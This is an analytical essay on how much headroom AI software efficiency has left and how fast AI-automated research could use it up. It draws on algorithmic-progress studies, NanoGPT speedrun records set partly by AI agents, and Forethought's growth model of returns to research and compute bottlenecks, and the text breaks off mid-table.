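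If human-level AI depends on one missing component, the first system to include it could have either more or less room for improvement. If researchers have already perfected the other parts, adding the component could take the system well past human level and leave little to improve. If nobody could test the other parts properly without it, those parts will probably be crude, and a burst of easy improvements should follow, as happened after the first laser.

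### Where the measured progress came from

Researchers can check both views against the history of language models. One study estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. A later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025), investigates which algorithms were responsible.

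One study started with a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) and the method of encoding each word's position in the text. Most of the changes affected the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. This is less than the 21.7 times found by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the improvements have overlapping effects.

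Published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raise the total to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of it to the transformer's advantage growing with the size of the training run. They trained transformers and LSTMs with up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. (Epoch AI reported figures of 6.3 and 26, which come from an earlier version of the paper.) By extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold advantage for the transformer.

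After Chinchilla, developers adopted a better balance between model size and training data, which contributes another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. All other changes contribute a 2.6-fold gain. With the transformer's gain, the total is about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, the better balance for 16% and the other changes for 12%.

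These figures seem to strongly favor Yudkowsky, but they are uncertain. The total would have to be 6.5 times larger to reach 22,000. If many small ideas make up the difference, the transformer's share falls to about 59%. The LSTM experiments also stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating a curve across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds the result plausible but the extrapolation heroic. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar effort might have made LSTMs scale better.

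People can also disagree about whether the transformer was one idea, because it combined several existing ones. Other researchers had added attention to older networks in 2014, and the residual connections that greatly improved AlphaGo Zero date from 2015. Hanson argued in 2011 that experienced AI researchers see most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones, and the transformer fits that description. But the combination mattered far more than its parts had separately, so a forecaster should still expect progress from such combinations to come in jumps.

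### An advantage that grows with scale

One change can go on producing measured progress for years. Suppose two designs are learning the same task. Halving the error rate takes 100 times as much computation with the old design but only ten times as much with the new one, although the new design is worse to begin with.

| Error rate | Old design, FLOP | New design, FLOP | Computation the new design needs |
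|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 times more |
| 16% | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | The same |
| 8% | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 10 times less |
| 4% | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 100 times less |
| 2% | 10²² | 10¹⁹ | 1,000 times less |

Suppose a laboratory adopts the new design when it can afford 10¹⁶ FLOP, and over the next six years its budget grows to 10¹⁹ while its researchers invent nothing more. Their efficiency still rises a thousandfold, or more than threefold a year, when measured against the old design, but it doesn't rise at all when measured against the new one. In a real example, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that transformers with mixtures of experts appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout.

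A rate of software progress measured while budgets were growing may therefore be too high to use in forecasting progress on fixed hardware. If most of the past progress came from larger training runs making better use of the transformer, that part will stop when the runs stop growing. But if somebody finds another design with a steeper curve, a company that already owns a huge cluster will get the whole large-scale advantage at once. In the table, a company with enough computation for the bottom row would gain a factor of 1,000 by switching.

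The top row shows why such a design could be hard to recognise. A researcher who compared the two designs at 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ FLOP would reject the better one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a survey of language-model research since 2017, which found that the benefits of the largest advances became clear only with a lot of computation. Together, the improvements that help at any scale made a model with 165 million parameters only 3.5 times more efficient. Josephson estimates that the improvements that depend on scale gave a gain of 10 to 50 times or more.

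But the survey rests on very few cases. Nearly all the scale-dependent advances it found were the transformer and its variants. One of them, multi-query attention, saves memory when people run a large model but doesn't make training more efficient. Josephson's team also classified some improvements by whether they appeared only in the largest models, but an improvement's absence from small models is weak evidence that it doesn't work in them.

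Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. The table partly supports him. Someone who tested both designs at 10¹⁵, 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP would see the new one catch up and then take the lead, and could guess that it would stay ahead at larger scales. Josephson answers that even the small experiments of leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of the best chips. These companies can probably identify a promising design without a full-sized training run, but a researcher with one or two chips might not be able to.

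### Data and smaller improvements

Epoch AI attributes most of the recent progress to better data. Its central estimate implies that training became about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs are too similar to explain a gain that large. Developers pay heavily for good data. Surge AI, which sells training data written by human experts, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

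Timing also favours data as an explanation. According to Epoch AI, models improved a lot over the year to February 2026 although training runs hardly grew. Better data can explain that improvement, but an advantage that grows with the size of the training run can't.

Some of the gain from data isn't available to the most advanced model, though. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of an older one, BERT, with 3% of the training computation. DistilBERT learned by imitating BERT, so the 3% leaves out the computation used to train BERT. The first human-level AI could use this method to train copies of itself that need less computation, but it would have no better model to learn from.

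Progress through data looks like Hanson's city. Each improved collection of chemistry problems or legal documents makes a model somewhat better at one thing, and no single collection makes a large difference overall. It is harder to say how much these improvements have added up to.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attempts a breakdown. Byrnes is a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, and he says plainly that he has never trained a large language model. He divides progress since 2018 into five groups:

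- changes to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the transformer, which he thinks add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year
- methods that let models handle long documents, which he considers important but can't put a number on
- adapting software to particular chips and models, which might make a hasty first version 20 times faster
- better data, including text written by stronger models
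- new abilities, such as step-by-step reasoning, that a measure of efficiency doesn't capture well

The gains from adapting software to chips are limited, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. They may also be smaller than Byrnes thinks. A commenter collected figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025 and found that the share of the chips' capacity the runs used varied by less than a factor of two. Engineers worked hard just to keep that share from falling as clusters grew.

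Byrnes checks his estimates against nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy released with its training code. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, adaptation to hardware by 2.5 and better data by 8.

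Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to exactly 600, and only the total and the trend in hardware prices come from measurements. If the factor for hardware is about right, software made the job 100 times cheaper, which is slightly less than a doubling every year and at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. However, GPT-2 was small and had no later training in reasoning, so the figure may not apply to the largest models.

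Commenters objected that Byrnes had underestimated the small improvements. One listed about fifteen changes in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them, an optimizer called Muon, made training about twice as efficient. A co-author of the paper replied that it covered progress only up to mid-2023, before many of these changes. Byrnes had first estimated the total gain from learning algorithms at three to five times, and he raised it to ten after such objections. Three or four improvements the size of Muon would account for the entire tenfold gain, so the list may well be incomplete.

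### A simple design that nobody has found

Byrnes takes the modest total as a sign that people who work on one kind of AI soon get close to the best it can do. If so, most of the remaining room for improvement is in a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a much more powerful, undiscovered design with a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack.

His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure everywhere, and he regards it as essentially one learning algorithm that starts with random connections. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome. Humans learned to farm, do mathematics and build rockets without any change to this design. Despite decades of effort, nobody knows how it works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

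Byrnes expects a system based on it to reach human level with about a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. His example is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new design would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 50,000 times less than the largest training runs of 2026, and 50 times less than Forethought's estimate of the computation in a person's first 30 years. If he is right, this one change could cut the computation needed to train a human-level AI built from language models by more than four orders of magnitude.

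He also expects very little warning. Once the new kind of system does anything that looks like general intelligence, he thinks making it superhuman in essentially every field might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress with language models, the same step takes millions of person-years.

This difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written, but Byrnes thinks imitation can't take it far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so it would be unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do useful intellectual work, it would already have solved the hard problems, and it could pass human level with more training and minor adjustments. He can't think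 of an obstacle that would let such a system become clearly promising but then hold it back from superhuman ability through hundreds of person-years of work.

One reply is that somebody would have found such a valuable idea already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points to some that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also notes that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Pearl and others worked out a simple framework. Another reply is that language models will find the new design. Byrnes expects them to remain research tools, much like programming software. That expectation looks less secure now that language models can search for better training methods on their own, although they have mostly found small improvements so far.

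Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed objection in a comment on the essay. He argued that people will build and use weaker versions first. An early version might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain but better than people at some tasks, and developers could combine it with language models to cover its weaknesses. They could also have it rely more on imitating people than the brain does, to get useful results sooner. He expects somebody to use a huge cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

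He also denied that a simple core has to lead to quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, yet getting from the basic idea to the models took many years of research.

The size of today's clusters favours Greenblatt's view. By Byrnes's figures, a version of the design that wasted 99.9% of its computation would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 used and a fiftieth of the largest runs of 2026. Developers could therefore use the design long before they had made it efficient. But a developer would have to commit that much computation to an obscure method, and Byrnes expects the early versions to do nothing that language models don't already do better. The disagreement depends on whether a crude version would be useful for anything. Crude neural networks were useful, and Greenblatt notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through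 the range of human ability.

The efficiency of the first human-level system matters more than its timing for estimating how much it could improve. It would have a great deal of room to improve if it used a version of a new design that was a thousand times less efficient than it could be. It would have much less if it appeared only after its makers had perfected the design on a few chips, although its owners could immediately make it larger.

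### AI-run searches and training records

Competitions to train the same model faster offer more evidence of how much room for improvement is left. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants use eight H100 graphics processors to train a language model with 124 million parameters until its loss falls to 3.28. Karpathy's original code took 45 minutes in early 2024. By January 2025 volunteers had cut the time to three minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The time stayed near three minutes until July, then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds by the autumn.

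That is a 19-fold improvement on the same type of chip, and no single idea accounts for it. Entrants changed the optimizer, limited how far back the model looks in the text, used less precise arithmetic and made dozens of other adjustments. The record supports Hanson's view that small improvements add up, but also shows that they became harder to find. Some of the savings apply only to this model and these chips, so the competition doesn't show that developers could train a frontier model 19 times faster.

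AI agents, which are models that can write code and run experiments by themselves, have joined the search, though they were poor at it at first. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code for one speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next, and they struggled even with hints about what had changed.

By April 2026 agents had helped set four records. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged all four to be real improvements but none to be deep. One agent changed how the program reads memory, for example, and another adjusted the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. An agent called Station also found that the software had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR considers these contributions similar to recent human ones. It also notes that a person shared the credit for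 each record, and that nobody has reported how many attempts failed. Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, describes one of the record-setting systems, which repeatedly modifies a program, measures the result and uses it to choose the next modification.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger search, carried out in May. Two commercial coding agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They could change the optimizer and various settings but not the architecture. After about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of processor time, the better agent's entry needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

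Larger improvements were still available after 10,000 runs had gained only 2%. A later comparison by Prime Intellect puts the human record at 2,600 steps, 11% below what the agents had reached in May. Starting from 3,290 steps, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in about nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. No other model closed much more than half. A search may therefore stop finding improvements for lack of ideas, long before it reaches the limit.

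The cost of further progress also gives some idea of how much is left. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. If improvements didn't become harder to find, halving the training time would take about 70 of them and cost around $175,000. A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million, so companies have good reason to pursue improvements even if each costs hundreds of times as much as one in the speedrun.

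Agents that are free to change the architecture may find improvements that a narrower search misses. *AutoScientists* (2026) divided agents into three teams, for architecture, optimizer and training schedule, and had them improve nanochat using five-minute training runs on one processor. Their first improvement was to swap the order of two operations inside the attention step, which a single agent working on the same code had not proposed in 100 attempts. But this was also a small change, and a five-minute run could not have revealed a design like the one in the table, which is worse than its rival until the training run is large enough.

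Agents may also give up on unfamiliar approaches too soon. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents shared a cluster and tried to improve the later stages of a model's training, where it learns to reason and follow instructions. They ran 500 jobs and passed ideas to one another within hours, and after the first day every new best result combined the work of several agents. But they mostly recombined known methods. Within the first hour all four had built on the same public collection of worked reasoning, and they later dropped alternatives that scored lower. A new approach often does worse at first than one that people have refined for years, so agents working this way would probably discard it.

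## Turning an estimate of headroom into a speed of progress

Two people who agree that software could still improve a millionfold may disagree about whether that would take months or decades. The speed depends largely on who does the research. Once AI systems can do all of it, better software also supplies more researchers, but those researchers face harder problems because the easy improvements have already been made. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought built a growth model of these two effects that can be used to convert headroom into speed.

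### Research that produces its own researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduces the idea with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

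Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If nothing stopped this pattern, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

The returns to research, r, depend on how much more research each doubling takes than the last. If each doubling takes three times as much, r is about 0.6, and if it takes one and a half times as much, r is about 1.7. If it takes exactly twice as much, r is 1, and progress continues at a steady pace because the number of researchers has also doubled.

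Forethought's full model has three equations. Without the constants that set the units, they are:

1. research labour = software
2. research input = labour^α × chips^(1 − α)
3. growth rate of software = (research input)^λ ÷ software^β

In the first equation, software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. The second equation combines this research labour with a fixed number of chips for experiments. Forethought's central value for α is 0.5, so doubling the labour raises research input by only 41%.

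In the third equation, λ accounts for researchers duplicating work or otherwise getting in one another's way. With λ at 0.6, 41% more research input makes progress 23% faster. The last exponent, β, measures how much harder improvements become to find. With β at 0.25, each doubling of software slows later progress by a factor of 1.19. The two effects nearly cancel, since 1.23 divided by 1.19 is about 1.035, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before.

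Forethought simplifies this by defining p as λ × α and r as p ÷ β. Doubling the number of researchers working in parallel makes progress 2^p times as fast, and the rule for doubling times becomes

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so each doubling is quicker than the last. With p at 0.3, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before if r is 2.4, and 15% more if r is 0.6.

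The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and p affects how quickly the pace changes. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and r stays at 3. If extra researchers never got in one another's way and needed no extra chips, p would be 1, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and efficiency would become infinite in under three months. With p at 0.3, reaching that point would take nearly eight months.

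Progress can also be fast while it is slowing down. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, p is 1 and r is 0.7, and the first five doublings of software take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

Software can't become infinitely good, so Forethought adds a ceiling to its model. Each time software doubles, r falls by the same amount, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and software can double 40 times, r falls by 0.03 with each doubling. Progress starts to slow when r drops below 1, at the seventh doubling, and by the twentieth r is 0.6.

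### What more headroom does to the pace

These rules give a simple formula for how headroom affects the speed of progress. The derivation and the figures in the next two tables follow from Forethought's model but are not Forethought's own.

Let H be the number of doublings between the first system and the ceiling, and let r0 be the starting value of r. After n doublings, r is r0 × (1 − n/H). Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, which happens after

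n = H(1 − 1/r0)

Until then, each doubling multiplies the pace by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)). To find the highest pace, we add up the exponents for all the doublings before that point. Treating progress as continuous turns the sum into an integral:

peak pace ÷ starting pace ≈ 2^(pH[1 − (1 + ln r0)/r0])

An order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings. The table uses p = 0.3 and shows headroom of 6, 16 and 24 orders of magnitude. The first two are the ends of the range Forethought got by comparing AI training with human learning.

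| Starting r | Share of headroom used when acceleration ends | Peak for H = 20 | Peak for H = 53 | Peak for H = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.7 | 41% | 1.5 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| 2.4 | 58% | 2.5 times | 11 times | 38 times |
| 3.6 | 72% | 4.6 times | 57 times | 440 times |

Forethought's code counts whole doublings, which gives slightly higher peaks, such as 2.6 instead of 2.5. If r starts below 1, the pace never rises above its starting level.

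Large headroom therefore makes little difference to the peak pace unless returns are also high. With r at 1.2, increasing the headroom from 6 to 24 orders of magnitude raises the peak by only about a fifth. Acceleration ends when software has used a sixth of the headroom, and even the first doubling shortens the next by only about 3%. With r at 2.4, the same increase in headroom raises the peak 15-fold.

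Headroom still determines how far progress can go. Suppose software had been doubling every three months and AI researchers make progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. If r starts at 1.2 and there are 6 orders of magnitude of headroom, software doubles 17 times in the first year, a gain of about 130,000-fold. With 16 orders of magnitude, it doubles 28 times, or about 270 million-fold. The peak pace is only about a tenth higher in the second case, but progress stays near that pace for longer.

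Progress is much slower in the second year, with one more doubling in the first case and six more in the second. Because r falls to zero at the ceiling, the last doublings take impractically long. A forecaster who expects software to use up all its headroom soon after AI takes over the research is assuming either returns much higher than 1.2 or returns that don't fall much until software is close to the ceiling.

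### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. If efficiency doubles every nine months while cumulative research doubles every 12 months, r is 12 ÷ 9, or about 1.3. The main difficulty is finding a good measure of research.

The best data comes from chess. The developers of Stockfish test each proposed change over many games and record how much it raises the program's rating. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those gains into equivalent amounts of computation and measures research by the number of tests. It finds an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below 1, the threshold for acceleration, but the data doesn't rule out a value above it.

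For other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, so each estimate is based on a single data point. The table also includes the American economy, for which Epoch AI gives both a published estimate and its own recalculation.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| American economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
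| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability (deciding whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |

The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. The figures also measure different things, training efficiency for computer vision and sample efficiency for reinforcement learning. The number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends instead on how much compute each one takes to run.

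Forethought considered the vision estimate most relevant. It adjusted it for the limited supply of chips and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, and got 1.7. It then subtracted 0.5 for the easy improvements that developers would use up by 2030, which gave a central value of 1.2.

That subtraction depends on headroom. Forethought assumed a ceiling 10 orders of magnitude away, so r would fall by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of progress, and it expected three orders of magnitude by 2030. If the ceiling were only 6 orders of magnitude away, the same method would put r at about 0.85 by then, and progress would slow from the start. If it were 16 away, r would be about 1.4. A more distant ceiling can therefore speed up progress, because returns would be higher when AI takes over the research. The simulation leaves out this connection because it draws r and the remaining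 headroom separately.

Estimates for language models depend heavily on the choice of data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI first measured research by counting published papers and estimated that r was above 1. But that count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision.

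They then used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on computation about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency across the field improved about threefold. If computation accounts for two thirds of research input, those growth rates imply an r of about 0.96. This measure has a similar weakness, because OpenAI also learns from research done elsewhere.

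The 0.96 figure is the return when staff and chips grow together. If only the AI workforce grows, Ho and Whitfill would divide all their estimates by about three, which puts every one below 1. Forethought already applies a similar reduction to reach its 1.2, but it attributes half of progress to labour instead of a third. With a third, its central r would be 0.8. A fairly small disagreement about how much research needs chips can therefore determine whether progress accelerates in the model.

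Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives reasons to raise the estimate and reasons to lower it. Its author now thinks that software efficiency improves about tenfold a year instead of threefold. In the calculation for OpenAI, this would roughly double r, to about 2, or 0.67 with the number of chips fixed. But if much of the measured progress came from using the transformer in ever larger training runs, the estimates include gains that came from more chips rather than from researchers' work. On balance, the author thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

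### Forethought's inputs and results

Forethought ran its model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Headroom, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is the jump in pace when AI takes over the research. Forethought imagines 30 copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, which together supply 900 times as much labour. If all of that labour counted as extra researchers working in parallel, a p of 0.3 would make progress about 7.7 times as fast (900^0.3). Faster thinking should help more than extra copies, since it also speeds up work that has to happen in sequence.

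Forethought also drew on interviews with five AI researchers, who guessed that such a workforce would make AI progress as a whole between 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software supplies half of all AI progress, software would have to improve 10 times as fast for a fivefold overall speedup without more chips. When the same researchers estimated the effects of particular changes, such as fewer bugs and more small experiments, their answers implied 28 times. *AI 2027* reached 21 times by asking how much a tenfold cut in computation would slow researchers down, to which the usual answer was 40%.

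In about 60% of Forethought's runs, software improvements produced at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in about 20% they produced at least ten. For the same progress within four months, the figures were about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" here means the combined gains from software and extra chips in a typical recent year, so software alone must improve as much as it usually does in two years to match it.

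The initial speed-up accounts for much of the first result. A steady sixfold speed-up is enough for three years of progress in one year, and about 60% of the initial speed-ups Forethought sampled were above six. Ten years of progress in one year would take either a steady 20-fold speed-up or a smaller initial one followed by strong acceleration, which needs both high returns and a distant ceiling.

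The same pattern appeared in a later test, when Forethought's Davidson raised the top of the headroom range by six orders of magnitude after a reader questioned it. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years rose by roughly 10 percentage points. Davidson has also accepted that headroom is much more uncertain than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

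Two other versions of the model gave similar results for three years of progress. In one, developers have to use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, because otherwise the time needed to train each new model would hold progress back. If software would normally double five times before the pace of progress doubled, it has to double six times in this version.

The other version starts with the AI of 2025 and increases its contribution to research over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Forethought attributes the increase to the inputs. Because this version starts earlier, it uses a central r of 1.7 and about three more orders of magnitude of headroom.

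Someone who reuses the model but measures headroom in one unit and speed in another could be wrong by more than a factor of two about how long the headroom will last. Forethought assumes that software has been doubling every three months, which would improve it by six orders of magnitude in five years. Forethought also says that effective training compute has grown about tenfold a year, with half of the progress coming from software. At software's share of that rate, the same improvement would take 12 years. The faster rate presumably includes gains in capability and running cost that the slower one leaves out.

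### When returns fall early or late

Forethought has no direct evidence that r falls in a straight line, and says the assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns could stay high until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling, or collapse much earlier, for example if most of the remaining improvements required experiments too large for the available chips.

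The next table compares the peak pace under three assumptions, again with p at 0.3. In the early-fall case, r falls linearly and reaches zero after 10 doublings, or three orders of magnitude, however distant the true ceiling is. In the late-fall case, r stays at its starting value until one order of magnitude is left, and the table ignores any acceleration after that.

| How returns fall | r = 1.2, H = 20 | r = 1.2, H = 53 | r = 2.4, H = 20 | r = 2.4, H = 53 |
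|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.03 times | 1.03 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| In a straight line | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 11 times |
| Late | 1.8 times | 5.6 times | 7.6 times | 410 times |

If returns fall early, extra headroom has no effect on the pace, because researchers get stuck long before they reach the ceiling. If returns fall late, headroom matters even when r is only 1.2, because a small acceleration that continues for 50 doublings becomes a large one. The conclusion that headroom has little effect at modest returns therefore depends on the straight-line assumption.

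Past cases show both patterns. In the largest-sum problem, returns stayed high until the last improvement reached the minimum number of steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers made rapid progress for less than a year before it slowed sharply. Nobody knows how close they are to the shortest possible time, so returns may have fallen early, or little headroom may be left. A general AI system combines many kinds of software, so its overall returns might fall more smoothly than those for a single problem.

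Ho and Whitfill object more broadly to the type of model Forethought uses. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but forecasters now apply it to research labour that grows by orders of magnitude. It also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so an infinite number of them would make infinite progress immediately. Forethought partly avoids this by limiting the initial speed-up to a factor of 32. Most such models also treat better AI as more copies of a researcher, while the intelligence explosion people usually imagine involves researchers becoming cleverer. Making researchers twice as clever might speed up progress far more than doubling their number, but there is little evidence for estimating the difference.

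### Faster and slower forecasts

Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that an intelligence explosion might last "months or years, or days or seconds" (as quoted by Forethought). The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less certain in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but found it plausible that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks.

Forethought's model can produce something close to Bostrom's faster cases, but only with extreme inputs. With the highest values in Forethought's ranges (an initial speed-up of 32, r of 3.6, p of 0.6 and headroom of 16 orders of magnitude), the first doubling takes about three days, and software uses up nearly all its headroom in less than two weeks. With the central values, the first doubling alone takes 11 days. An explosion lasting seconds would need something the model leaves out, such as a new kind of AI that improved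 without long experiments or training runs.

Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, while Forethought relies on recent trends in machine learning. If the next large improvement is a new design of the kind Steven Byrnes expects, those trends may be a poor guide to it. Forethought accepts that its smooth curves leave out both such a change and the possibility that current methods stop improving soon after AI takes over the research. It therefore thinks it has underestimated the chances of both very fast and very slow outcomes.

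*AI 2027* also predicts faster progress than Forethought does. By a rough calculation, Forethought gives about a 20% chance that progress will be faster than *AI 2027*'s median forecast. *AI 2027* relies less on estimates of r. It estimates how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI, then divides that time by the expected speed-up from AI.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are much more sceptical. Forethought reports that they doubt a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress. In Forethought's model, acceleration also ends after one order of magnitude if r is 1.2, its central value, and headroom is at its lowest estimate. But software in the model then improves by several more orders of magnitude within the year, because the pace is high when acceleration ends and falls slowly.

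METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since estimated that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

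If software normally supplies half of all progress and the other half hasn't sped up, a doubling of the overall pace means software is improving about three times as fast. In the version of Forethought's model that starts in 2025, the central path would have reached about 2.7 times by October 2026, the lowest 1.3 and the highest about 8. METR's range, converted the same way, runs from 1.2 to 4.8, so it is evidence mainly against the highest path.

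Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gives a much faster forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In Forethought's terms, r must stay above 1 for the acceleration to keep compounding after AI has taken over all the research.

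A twofold speed-up doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Adding AI labour to a human workforce speeds up research even when r is 0.5, and the pace can keep rising until AI has taken over every task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that there are no strong diminishing returns so far. But weak diminishing returns would be enough to stop the acceleration, and they would be hard to detect. With p at 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and about 2% more if r is 0.9. No benchmark measures the pace of progress precisely enough to distinguish those two cases within a few months.

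## What could keep the headroom from being used quickly

In Forethought's growth model, AI researchers speed up software progress for as long as returns to research stay high. Several things could slow progress sooner. The researchers might run short of chips to test ideas on, or of data good enough to train better models. Each new model also takes weeks or months to train. And weaker AI systems may have made the easiest improvements before the first human-level one arrives.

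### Compute for experiments

Most new ideas in AI fail, and researchers usually have to train a model to find out which ones work. If a company replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI researchers and bought no more chips, each AI would have a thousandth as much computation for experiments as each human had.

Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two inputs, called the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

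pace of progress = [½ × chips^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Chips and labour both start at 1, so the pace does too. The number ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the one in Forethought's growth model, where 100 times the labour gives 10 times the research input. If ρ is below 0, a shortage of either input limits progress, however much there is of the other.

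If ρ is −0.2 and the number of chips stays fixed, labour^ρ shrinks as labour grows. It is 0.63 with ten times the labour, 0.25 with a thousand times, and close to zero with an unlimited supply. The bracket therefore never falls below ½, and ½ to the power −5 is 32, so even an infinite number of AI researchers couldn't make progress more than 32 times as fast. The table gives the pace for other values of ρ.

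| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Limit |
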